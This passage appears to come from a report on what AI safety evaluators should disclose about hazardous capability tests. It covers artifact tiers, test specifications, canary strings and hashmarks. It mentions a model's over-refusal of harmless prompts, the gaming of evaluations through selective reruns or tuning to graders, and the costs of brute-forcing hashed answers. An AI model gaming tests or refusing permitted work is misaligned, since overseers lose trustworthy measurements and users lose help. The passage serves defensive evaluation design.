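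*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for cooperation among national AI safety institutes, places detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area". Sharing them would let more institutes run tests, but a leak could help attackers draw out the capabilities the tests were meant to detect.

Much of the disagreement is about whether readers need the method itself or only a measure of how good it was. Suppose the developer in the fictional laboratory benchmark reports that two engineers spent 60 hours on prompts, gave the model a literature search tool and allowed ten attempts per question. Readers can tell that the engineers made an effort, but not whether they did the work well. If the developer also publishes the model's score on the 40 practice questions, a second team can try its own best prompts on those questions and compare scores, without either team revealing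 its prompts. The comparison is rough, because the model may have seen the practice questions in training, but a much higher score for the second team would suggest that the developer's elicitation was weak.

Some experts also argue, according to the Forum, that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability than when it reports that the model has one. One reason is that absence is harder to establish, since a single success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that has failed every attempt may still succeed later. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)), which may be enough for a patient attacker. Outsiders therefore need to know how many attempts the testers made and how hard they tried. Another reason is that developers have an interest in claiming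 that a capability is absent, since the claim can justify releasing a model with fewer safeguards.

Disclosure should be safer in this case too, because the model gave no dangerous help. But a stronger model may answer the same questions correctly, and a prompt that failed on the weak model may work on the strong one. The argument therefore supports publishing more about the attempts, the tools and the typical failures, but not releasing the hidden questions.

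If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the brief allows researchers to keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish only general information, such as the overall risk level.

### How MLCommons judged the hazard

Testers still need a way to decide how hazardous an artifact is. MLCommons, a membership organisation that produces AI benchmarks, described its approach when it published its jailbreak benchmark. It treated every disclosure as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. For each category of hazard it considered six things:

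- severity, or how bad the harm could be;
- scale, or how many people it could affect;
- reversibility, or whether anyone could undo the harm;
- lawful use, or whether the content serves any legitimate purpose;
- whether attackers lack information or material resources;
- the sophistication of the people likely to act on it.

If attackers already know what to do but cannot get the materials, publishing another fact may change little. Attackers' sophistication can count for or against publishing, since a skilled group may need only a hint, while a novice may fail even with full instructions. MLCommons lists the criteria without saying how much each should count, so two careful teams could reach different decisions.

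The criteria don't fully determine what MLCommons publishes. It scrutinised indiscriminate weapons closely because the worst outcomes are catastrophic, hard to contain and prevented mainly by a lack of specialised knowledge. It scrutinised child sexual exploitation just as closely because the content has no lawful purpose. MLCommons expects to keep withholding individual systems' results on weapons, but it plans to publish those on child exploitation eventually because child-safety experts advised that they would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

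MLCommons received this advice after circulating its preliminary results and disclosure plan, before release, to members of its working group and outside experts. Child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed the plan for that category, and participants in an international standards project on AI testing also gave input. One member organisation proposed publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error. MLCommons agreed, but found that its current method could not produce adequate margins, so it withheld those results.

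The condition is sensible, because a wrong figure about a named system could mislead defenders and unfairly damage a company. But the consultation was less independent than the number of participants might suggest. Staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA co-wrote the benchmark, so consulting members partly meant consulting companies that build AI. The outside experts therefore matter more. MLCommons intends to revisit the approach for the benchmark's next version and sees publication as one way to get feedback on it.

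### BioTIER's three risk sets

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) also uses graduated levels of risk, but sorts biological knowledge by who should be able to get it from an AI model. Fifteen subject experts wrote 542 prompts, which went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval.

| Risk set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a narrow group of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted researchers testing the safeguards |
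| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern): research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified scientists under institutional oversight |
| Related Biology: harmless biology, including harmless questions about dangerous subjects | 144 | Everyone |

These sets cannot replace the Forum's tiers, though they look similar, because a question and its answer can need different tiers. A question on a catastrophic topic may reveal almost nothing, while a correct answer to it would be dangerous. *BioTIER* is more useful for judging how sensitive a subject is. Ten of the 24 themes in its harmless set lie close to the boundary. These examples help because a guide that lists only forbidden subjects encourages reviewers to withhold everything close to them.

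The team also had to decide what to disclose about its results. It offers the data on request to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. It reported that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one dangerous theme, but did not name the theme. It did name all 52 models in its ranking, including one that refused only 5.6% of the prompts it should have refused.

The ranking fits the Forum's exception for publicly available models but is in tension with its advice not to draw undue attention to especially vulnerable ones. Marshall and colleagues argue that public comparison gives developers an incentive to improve. But the ranking also shows a malicious user which model to try, and in the paper's own analysis the most permissive model already answered 95% of the prompts. The ranking is probably still worth publishing, since anyone can find a permissive model by trying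 a few, and it saves an attacker less work than the hidden theme would have.

### Sorting the fictional benchmark

Suppose some of the 200 hidden questions in the fictional laboratory benchmark concern techniques that also matter for work with dangerous pathogens. The benchmark's makers might sort the artifacts like this.

| Artifact | Tier | Who may see it | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 practice questions and their answers | Public | Anyone | No review, since nobody can withdraw them |
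| Model version, number of questions and attempts, score of 130 out of 200 | Public | Anyone | Before each new report |
| Names of the five topics | Trusted; the public sees only "laboratory troubleshooting" | Vetted researchers and government testers | When the makers change the topics |
| 200 hidden questions | Trusted | Named reviewers who have signed a secrecy agreement | After a leak, or when the benchmark retires |
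| Answer key | Trusted, one topic at a time | Subject experts checking that topic | When a checker reports an error, or when the benchmark retires |
| Scoring rule | Public, without the marking points for single questions | Anyone | When the makers change the marking |
| Hours spent on elicitation and kinds of tools | Public | Anyone | Before each new report |
| Exact elicitation prompts | Trusted | Named testers at safety institutes and other developers | When a stronger model appears |
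| Results question by question | Trusted | Reviewers recounting the score | After any leak of the questions |
| The model's 200 written answers | Private | The developer, the testing team and a government body that needs them | When a defence appears, or when experts find that they overestimated the hazard |

The makers apply one rule to all 200 hidden questions, although many are harmless, to avoid drawing attention to the rest. They also keep the 70 wrong answers private, because an answer can get one step wrong and still give useful advice on the others. The Forum would normally put a private dataset in its private tier, but it allows sharing through trusted networks in some cases, and these questions need outside checking.

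A review can also lead to less openness. If a stronger model appears, the elicitation prompts may become more dangerous, and the makers may need to share them with fewer people.

### Default openness or default caution

Some artifacts could reasonably go in either of two tiers, so testers need a default. Under Navaie's form, a restriction fails without a complete justification, which favours openness. The Forum's rule is more cautious, requiring high confidence before information goes to more people.

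Publishing a test lets outsiders find its flaws. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice biology test that measures harmless knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so a score of 46% is not evidence of knowledge. The team discarded every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left a more robust set of 868 questions.

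Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of very difficult questions, was corrected in a similar way. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, an outside group, concluded that about 29% of the test's biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading and released a smaller, vetted version. Scale AI then revised its paper on the exam and put the error rate at 18%, according to an update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The two groups still disagree, but other experts can examine the questions and judge for themselves.

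Closed tests contain errors too. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June update addressed errors in 42% of them. Outsiders could not have found most of these errors. But Epoch AI did find them, and three benchmarks on different subjects cannot show that open tests are generally corrected faster.

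Secrecy can also hide weak work or bad news. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that companies and others may have strong reasons to suppress information unless the law protects those who disclose it. Outside checks seem rare even among safety researchers. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. This evidence is limited because the sample is small and had only one coder.

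The best argument for caution is that testers cannot undo publication. Wrongly withholding a harmless artifact for a year loses a year of scrutiny, but wrongly publishing a dangerous one gives it to attackers for good. Openness can also ruin the test, because it makes contamination more likely and, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* points out, lets developers tune their models to satisfy a public grader.

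Secrecy can also do permanent damage. Suppose a hidden test has a bad answer key and wrongly shows that a model is harmless. If the developer then releases the model's weights, nobody can recall them. Withholding material for a year does little harm only if someone reviews the decision when the year ends.

The evidence for openness mostly concerns material that is fairly safe to publish. WMDP-Bio was designed to avoid hazardous knowledge, and FrontierMath covers mathematics. This evidence supports publishing methods, counts and harmless questions by default, but it does little to justify publishing correct answers to dangerous questions. For hazardous artifacts, caution is the better default as long as the makers arrange for someone to check them, because they can't rely on outsiders to find errors in a test that few people can see.

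### Noticing too much secrecy or too little

Marshall and colleagues measured both kinds of error in AI models by counting refusals of dangerous prompts and answers to harmless ones. Counting only refusals of dangerous prompts would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on dangerous prompts, 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, and many of those refused few dangerous ones.

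Testers can check their disclosure decisions by having an outside expert review a sample of the artifacts they withheld and a sample of those they published. If many of the withheld artifacts turn out to be harmless or already easy to find, that suggests too much secrecy. The expert can also try to work out from the published artifacts something that their makers meant to hide, and success suggests too little secrecy.

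Other signs of excessive secrecy are easier for outsiders to see: overdue reviews in the public log, qualified applicants waiting months for access, or reports that leave out harmless facts such as the number of questions. But outsiders can't see these signs if they don't know the test took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists complete silence as one option for assessments inside AI companies, because it reveals the least. Another option is to publish the developer's name, the purpose and the dates but no findings, so outsiders at least know what to ask about.

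Too little secrecy is harder to detect, because attackers don't reveal which documents helped them. Test scores can sometimes reveal a leak. Suppose the makers of the fictional benchmark give outside reviewers 40 hidden questions and keep the other 160 to themselves. A later model correctly answers 65% of the 160 unshared questions but 90% (36) of the 40 shared ones. If both sets are equally difficult, the gap is more than three standard errors, so somebody has probably leaked the 40 questions. But the makers learn of the leak only after the damage is done, and test scores would not reveal a leak to an attacker who trains no model.

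Developers have less reason to withhold too much if it can't get them a good result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes letting outside evaluators return a finding of "insufficient evidence". If a developer and an evaluator can't agree on access, an arbitration authority would decide whether the developer must hand over the material or may offer an adequate substitute.

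## Writing a test specification others can follow

Once a team has decided what it can publish, it has to write a specification that sets out the rules for building, running and scoring the test. The specification should be detailed enough for others to run the test, rebuild it or find fault with it. This matters more for hazardous tests than for ordinary ones, because most readers will never see the questions and can judge the test only by its rules.

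Two honest teams can get different results if the specification leaves out any of these fields.

| Field | How results diverge without it |
|---|---|
| Capability and threat | One team tests whether a model helps novices, the other whether it saves experts time, and both report "biology risk" |
| Item format | A model can guess a quarter of the answers when each question offers four choices, but few when it must write its own |
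| Writing and review of items | One team's experts check every answer, while the other team's key has errors that lower the score |
| Scoring rule | One marker accepts a partly correct answer and another rejects it |
| Model version | The developer updates the model between the two tests |
| Safeguards on or off | One team's model refuses many questions, so it looks ignorant when it is only cautious |
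| Elicitation budget | One team spends an afternoon on prompts and the other spends 60 hours |
| Tools | One team's model can look up facts that the other team's model must recall |
| Number of runs | One team reports an average and the other reports the best of ten attempts |
| Stopping rule | One team stops after a planned number of runs, the other when it likes the score |
| Version number | One team uses the corrected answer key and the other uses the old one |

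The number of runs matters because models with the same average score can behave very differently. Suppose a steady model always answers the same 130 of the fictional benchmark's 200 hidden questions correctly, while an erratic model has a 65% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. Both average 65%. But if a team allows three attempts and counts a question as solved when any attempt is right, the steady model still scores 65% and the erratic one scores about 96% (1 − 0.35³). An attacker who can recognise a right answer would get much more from the erratic model. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws a similar distinction between AI agents that fail on a fixed set of tasks and agents that fail unpredictably. The researchers ran each task five times in their own study and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

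A stopping rule sets when a single attempt ends and when the whole test ends. Suppose a developer hopes to score below a danger threshold, and each full run has a 20% chance of doing so by luck. If the developer can run the test five times and report the lowest score, that chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers tend to look for bugs after an alarming score and to stop looking after a reassuring one. *Best Practice* (July 2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, describes preregistration as the remedy, meaning that testers write down and approve their experiments before they start work on the model.

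### What the joint testing exercises found

Institutes in this network have run three joint exercises to learn how test methods affect results. *International joint testing exercise*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the third, reports that the first two showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The evidence from the third was more mixed.

For the cybersecurity part, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, at most 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and a temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are) of 0.7. Each team then varied some of the settings. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost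 no extra successes, and changing a single tool or prompt made no significant difference. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their ability.

The choice of marker mattered more. In another part of the exercise, led by Singapore, two AI models judged whether agents had behaved safely in tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. One judge disagreed with human markers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages the judges were too lenient. If human markers passed 40% of an agent's runs and every disagreement with the first judge were a wrongly awarded pass, the first judge's pass rate would be 63%. This is the extreme case, but it shows why a specification should identify the judge model and how often people checked its marks.

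UK AISI acknowledges that the cybersecurity tests covered few models and settings and had limited statistical power, so some settings that seemed harmless may still affect the results. The same temperature change affected one model but not the other, so testers cannot safely decide in advance which settings to leave out of the specification.

A test specification should name the company hosting the model as well as the model version. The International Network warns that hosts may run the same model in ways that materially change its abilities, for instance by compressing it or reducing how much text it can take in. The way a host groups requests can also change a model's answers, even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely next token.

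### Public method, private content

Nearly all of these fields can be public even when the questions are not. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that benchmarks should combine private content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) with a public design (what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so).

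Their main argument for private content is contamination. They cite a report that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. They also draw on economic models in which people who don't know exactly how they will be judged have less reason to game the measure. These models support secrecy if developers are gaming the test, but openness may work better if knowing the test leads them to make real improvements. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer may prefer a low score, and if it knew the questions, it could train its model to refuse those and little else.

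One argument for making a test's design public is that readers otherwise cannot tell whether the test measures what its name claims. The SAT, the American college entrance test, is a model for this. Its makers keep current questions secret but publish the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Secrecy is harder to maintain for AI tests. A student remembers few of the questions, but a tester who uses a developer's online service sends it every question in full, and the developer can store them. The specification should therefore state where the model runs and whether its host keeps the questions.

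Truong and colleagues are concerned with gaming rather than misuse, but the risk of misuse also limits how much of the design testers can publish. A precise description of the skill under test may be an attention hazard. Testers can often publish evidence of what the test measures instead. If experienced technicians score 80% on the fictional benchmark and first-year students score 30%, readers learn that it measures practical skill without learning which techniques it covers.

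The paper classes scoring rules as private content, but it also lists scoring criteria among the things that must be open for people to trust a benchmark. For a hazardous test, the makers can publish the general scoring rule and seal the marking points for individual questions, as in the fictional benchmark.

A public method with private content is the best choice for dual-use tests. Some researchers would publish everything and deal with contamination by constantly adding new questions. This may work for school mathematics, but for a hazardous test it would mean publishing a steady supply of dangerous questions. Others would keep nearly everything secret and treat reproducibility as secondary, which would leave readers unable to tell a good test from a bad one. Keeping only the content private still does not prevent every kind of gaming. Truong and colleagues note that Meta reportedly tried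 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, and published only the strongest. A specification can guard against this by requiring developers to report every version they test.

DualChem, a recent dual-use test, also keeps its data private. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI developed the test's 600 chemistry questions with a US government centre, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally scored about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. Scale also supplies training data to AI developers, and Truong and colleagues worry that its earlier private tests may resemble the data it provides to clients. Keeping a test private cannot remove this conflict of interest,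 so the specification should disclose who wrote the questions and what business they do with the developers under test.

### Practice sets and sealed sets

A public practice set shows outsiders what the private prompts look like. MLCommons does this in AILuminate, its benchmark of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests. Developers can work with the practice prompts, while MLCommons bases the official grades on prompts it keeps hidden.

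Testers can use the practice set to find faults in their software and improve their prompts, then run the sealed set only for the final score. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, also recommends using held-back questions as a control for contamination. With only 40 practice questions, though, the fictional benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more.

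ISED argues that testers must withhold a large share of the test questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training. It calls the right amount to withhold an open question.

The International Network recommends keeping three separate groups of questions:

- two to five for first experiments;
- typically 70–80% of the total for improving prompts and settings;
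- typically 20–30% for the final score, which testers do not look at until they have finished tuning.

It calls tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The fictional benchmark reverses the proportions, using 40 questions for tuning and 200 for the score. This is acceptable because, according to the Network, the number of questions usually matters more than the percentage.

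The practice questions for a hazardous test must be harmless, so a prompt that works well on them may still trigger a refusal on the sealed questions, in which case the final score will understate what the model can do. To avoid this, the test's makers could write 20 extra sealed questions that testers use only to tune prompts.

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on sealed data. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. Each published result lists the dataset, task, model name, measure, score and uncertainty. The road map mentions no practice set, but according to NIST's *FAQs*, each task will have a specification document. NIST will protect both data and models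 as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret.

AITE is designed for data that its owners do not want to distribute, so it could also suit hazardous questions. Bringing the model to the data should also stop developers from collecting the questions through their own servers. But the programme has not yet shown that it works for this purpose. It launched with results from a single model, and its first three tasks cover quantum devices, genomics and video. NIST warns that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to others.

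### Canary strings

Some test makers add a canary string to their files. This is a long random code that appears nowhere else, so a developer can search its training data for the code and remove every file that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the first half of the code and ask for the rest. If the model completes it, its training data almost certainly included a file containing the code.

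A canary string works only if developers filter for it. *The Watermark Your Eval Set Still Needed* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, reports second-hand that an early version of GPT-4 had memorised several tasks from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests that carries a canary string. The string also fails if someone copies a question without it, translates the question or posts a screenshot. The questions that a developer's servers record during a test usually won't contain it either. Testers could add it to every prompt, but that might signal that the prompt is a test, and the International Network warns that such cues can change a model's behaviour.

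Canary strings offer no protection against misuse, because they do not stop a person from reading the file or a malicious developer from training on it. An attacker could even search the web for the string to find leaked copies. The test's makers can run the same search, and if they give each approved reader a copy with a different string, they can tell whose copy was carelessly leaked, though someone who leaks the questions on purpose can delete the string.

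### What the official guidance covers

NIST announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is about tests that a computer runs and scores. Its three parts cover choosing the aim and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the International Network still cited the draft in July.

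According to the Princeton comment, the draft asks testers to document their settings and qualify their claims, and it treats the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also suggests that testers consider publishing results for each question, and it describes releasing transcripts (the full records of what the model wrote) as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers go further, saying that meaningful safety evaluation of AI agents requires access to transcripts. In customer service transcripts, they found many wrong charges and refunds that they would have missed by looking only at the final scores.

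In a dual-use test, testers can follow this advice by showing the transcripts only to approved checkers and publishing harmless examples.

The International Network's guide builds on the NIST draft. It asks testers to keep full logs, record whether safeguards were on, justify that choice, and document any attempts to bypass the safeguards and the methods used. It also recommends three-part version numbers. For the fictional benchmark, correcting a software fault would change version 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, adding questions would make it 1.1.0, and replacing short answers with multiple choice would make it 2.0.0. Readers should not compare scores between versions whose first numbers differ. OpenAI's change to the format of ProtocolQA would have required a new first number.

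The Network mentions private questions only as a protection against contamination. Its guide also excludes much of the work that dual-use testing needs, such as building new tests, attacking safeguards, testing agents and measuring how much a model helps people compared with an ordinary internet search. NIST has started to fill the last of these gaps with a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it opened for comment on 24 November with a deadline of 22 February.

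The Canadian post deals with sensitive tests most directly. ISED advises testers not to publish datasets with detailed questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks. They should instead explain how they created and validated the data, describe it in general terms and perhaps give synthetic examples. They can share methods for bypassing safeguards with the model's developer or government institutes, but should not publish details that would let readers work out those methods. This is compatible with the Network's advice, because testers can document a method in full without publishing it.

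### A specification for the fictional benchmark

The specification for the fictional laboratory benchmark could fit on one page. A "sealed" entry is one that only the people named in the disclosure plan may see.

| Field | Entry | Public or sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.0.0, with a dated list of changes | Public |
| Capability | Finding the likely cause of a failed laboratory experiment | Public |
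| Threat | A person with basic training who uses a model to get past failed steps | Public in this form; full threat model sealed |
| Coverage | Five topics with 40 hidden questions each | Numbers public; topic names sealed |
| Item format | A description of the failure, answered in at most 100 words | Public |
| Items | 40 practice questions and 200 hidden ones | Practice questions public; hidden questions and key sealed |
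| Writing and review | Ten scientists wrote the questions; two others answered each one without seeing the key; the makers dropped any question on which they disagreed | Public; scientists' names sealed |
| Scoring rule | One mark for the correct cause; two people mark each answer and a third settles disagreements | Public; marking points for each question sealed |
| Model | Exact version, host, test dates and whether the host stores questions | Public |
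| Safeguards | Off for the main score; one extra run with them on; refusals counted separately | Public; any method of bypassing them sealed |
| Elicitation budget | Two engineers for 60 hours, using only the practice questions | Public; prompts sealed |
| Tools | Search of a fixed, offline collection of scientific papers | Public |
| Runs | Ten drafts per question, of which the model submits one; three full runs, with the first as the main score | Public |
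| Stopping rule | Each draft ends after 20,000 tokens; testing ends after the planned runs; only a software fault justifies a repeat, and the report lists every repeat | Public |
| Interests | Who paid for the test, and the writers' ties to AI developers | Public |

The search tool works offline because a model with internet access might find leaked answers. The makers require the two engineers to use only the practice questions, so that fewer people see the hidden ones. They accept that this restriction may lower the score, and they should report it as a limitation.

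Another team could build a similar test from the public entries alone, though it would have to guess the five topics. The makers can tell an approved team the topics in confidence. They can also publish a hash of the sealed entries.

### Checking that two sealed versions are equally hard

Suppose a government institute follows this specification and writes its own 200 hidden questions, and a model scores 65% on the original set but 59% on the institute's. The new questions may be harder, or the institute may have used worse prompts or stricter marking. The two teams can find out which without showing each other any hidden questions.

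The two teams first choose eight models of varied ability. Each team runs all eight on its own hidden questions and on the 40 practice questions, and then they exchange average scores. Suppose the models average 65% on the original hidden set and 59% on the institute's. If both teams get 70% on the practice questions, they are probably testing in the same way, so the institute's hidden questions are harder. If the institute's average is also six points lower on the practice questions, the likely cause is its prompts or marking.

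The teams should also compare each model's scores on the two sets. If seven models score about six points lower on the institute's set and the eighth scores 25 points lower, the eighth may have seen the original questions in training. Where they can, the teams should run open-weight models on their own computers, because testing through eight companies' services would send the hidden questions to all eight.

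Adding six points to every score on the harder set would be a poor correction, because scores on the two sets differ less for very strong and very weak models. A common statistical method estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. In its simplest form, log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. If the questions within each set are about equally hard, the fall from 65% to 59% corresponds to a rise in difficulty of about 0.26. A stronger model that scores 90% on the original set should then score about 87% on the institute's set, a drop of about three points.

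NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a more general method of this kind, which also estimates the difficulty of questions. NIST tested the method on 22 models and three public benchmarks, not on pairs of sealed tests. The two teams could use the practice questions to put their estimates on the same scale, then exchange only the average difficulty of each hidden set.

Two question sets can have the same average difficulty and still measure different skills. The first might have harder questions than the second on one topic and easier questions on another, so approved teams should also compare average scores for each of the five topics.

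The teams could avoid much of this work by writing 400 questions together and dividing them at random within each topic. Pairing questions of similar difficulty first would make the two sets even more alike. But the same people would then know both sets, and one leak could spoil both versions of the test. Writing the sets separately is safer for hazardous questions, even though the teams must then measure the difference in difficulty.

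## Using hashes to hide answers and to prove findings

The makers of a sealed test can publish a hash of the material they withhold. A hash is a short code that a public procedure, called a hash function, computes from a text, usually in a fraction of a second. The same text always gives the same code. SHA3-512, a standard hash function, turns any text, from a word to a library, into 512 bits, usually written as 128 digits and letters.

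Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the text. Someone who wants the text has to guess it, hash the guess and compare the two codes. A nearly correct guess doesn't help, because changing one letter changes the whole code. Finding two different texts with the same code is also infeasible.

Testers can use hashes to hide an answer key or to make a commitment. To hide a key, they publish a hash in place of each reference answer, so that anyone can mark a model's answers without seeing the correct ones. To make a commitment, they publish the hash of a text they are keeping secret, so that anyone later shown the text can check that the testers have not changed it. A hidden key must let people test guesses, because marking depends on it, but a commitment should make it practically impossible to find the text by guessing.

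### Hashmarks

Websites have long protected passwords by storing only their hashes. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the site's records gets only the hashes.

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) applied this idea to tests on sensitive subjects such as bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. Publishing the answers would be dangerous, but Bricman feared that compulsory closed-door testing would slow development and erode trust. The proposed alternative, a hashmark, has an answer key made of hashes. Experts and an auditor build it in four steps:

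1. Each expert writes questions in their own field, hashes the correct answers and sends the questions and hashes to the auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can, leave the rest blank and hash their new answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, and any question on which their hashes disagree.
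4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text with their hashed answers.

A developer can then ask a model the questions, hash its answers and count the matches. The auditor never receives a readable answer, so there is no master copy of the answer key to steal.

Before hashing an answer, the experts join it to the text of the question. Cryptographers call this added text a salt. Without it, an attacker could hash a long list of chemical names once and then look up the answers to every question that asks for a chemical. The salt gives the same answer a different hash in each question, so the attacker has to hash the list again for each one, even if they know the salt.

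Comparing hashes shows that experts agree only if their answers are written identically. If one expert writes "magnesium" and another writes "Mg", the hashes differ, and the auditor may drop a good question without learning why. The experts therefore need rules about spelling, units and capital letters. They could also publish a hash for each accepted spelling, though each one would give someone guessing the answer another chance of a match. Even when experts agree, the answer may be wrong, because they can share the same mistake.

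The answers must be exact but hard to guess. An attacker can crack a yes-or-no question by hashing both words. Bricman suggests asking for the standard name of a chemical, or for its structure in a standard notation. But many important skills can't be tested with such answers. The fictional laboratory benchmark requires an explanation of up to 100 words, which two people mark, and no two correct explanations would have the same hash. Its makers could ask for just the name of the faulty reagent, but that would test a narrower skill. An attacker could also probably find most of the answers by hashing a list of a few hundred common reagents.

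### The cost of guessing an answer

Bricman's main defence against guessing is a hash function that is slow on purpose. Argon2id, a function designed for passwords, lets its users choose how much time and memory each hash takes. With 100 MiB of memory and 128 passes over it, Bricman reports a rate of about one hash a minute on one core of a consumer processor. These are the resulting times for a hashmark with 200 questions:

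| Task | Hashes needed, at most | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer marks one answer to each question | 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| An attacker tries 10,000 answers to one question | 10,000 | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| An attacker tries a model's 100 best guesses at one question | 100 | 100 minutes | 1 minute |
| An attacker tries 100 guesses at every question | 20,000 | 14 days | 20 minutes |
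| An attacker tries 10,000 guesses at every question | 2,000,000 | 3.8 years | 33 hours |

Slow hashing works well against a curious person with a laptop, but much less well against anyone who can rent a thousand cores for a day. The memory requirement makes it harder to test many guesses at once on specialised chips, but a thousand cores need only about 100 GiB in total, which is not much for a data centre.

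The figure of one hash a minute dates from 2023, and current hardware may be faster. At this setting, each hash fills 12.5 GiB of memory (100 MiB × 128). A core that fills 1 GiB a second, a plausible speed today, would finish a hash in about 13 seconds and could try a model's 100 best guesses in about 21 minutes. Anyone setting up a hashmark should time the function on current machines and adjust the setting.

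A slower hash also takes honest users more time. If each hash were ten times slower, marking the 200 answers on one core would take 33 hours, and the attacker would still need only 100 times as long as the developer to try 100 guesses at every question. An answer's main protection is the number of plausible alternatives. At one hash a minute, 1,000 cores can test about 526 million guesses in a year, so a secret that must last a year needs far more alternatives than most factual questions have.

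AI models make guessing easier because they can put the most likely answers first. A model that rarely answers a question correctly on its first attempt may still give the right answer in its first hundred attempts. The list alone is of little use to a novice, who cannot tell which answer is right, but they can find out by checking each one against the hashmark.

Bricman acknowledges that this confirmation could help an attacker and that the protocol has no further defence against it. Bricman argues that a hashmark need only make guessing take more resources than other ways of getting the knowledge, and that a model able to rank the answer highly already partly knew it. The first argument is reasonable, but it weakens as models improve, because attackers can test better guesses against the same published hash. The makers cannot later withdraw the hash or make it slower to compute.

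Hashing the answers to several questions together would make guessing harder. Three questions with 100 plausible answers each take at most 300 minutes to crack separately, but together they have a million possible combinations, which would take one core nearly two years to try. But a model must then get all three right to score at all. If a model answers 65% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will score on only about 27% of the groups.

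### Visible questions and false reports

A hashmark hides the answers but publishes the questions, which can be an attention hazard. Bricman quotes a text from an al-Qaeda computer, published by *The Atlantic* in 2004, suggesting that the group became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates the harm that a public list of expert questions might cause.

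Bricman warns that a hashmark's obvious secrecy may attract attackers, including some who mean no harm and only want to show off their skill. The paper's remedy is to mix in many less sensitive questions so that attackers waste effort on them, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 20 of 200 questions were sensitive, a model could score 90% without getting any of them right, or 10% by getting only those 20 right. Both cases are unlikely, but a weaker version of the same problem would affect ordinary scores.

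Bricman also considers encrypting later questions in stages, so that a user would need the correct answers to the first batch to unlock the second. This would protect most of the questions from casual readers, but it would also stop most honest tests. If unlocking the next stage took ten correct answers, a model that gets 65% of questions right would have only about a 1% chance of unlocking it (0.65¹⁰).

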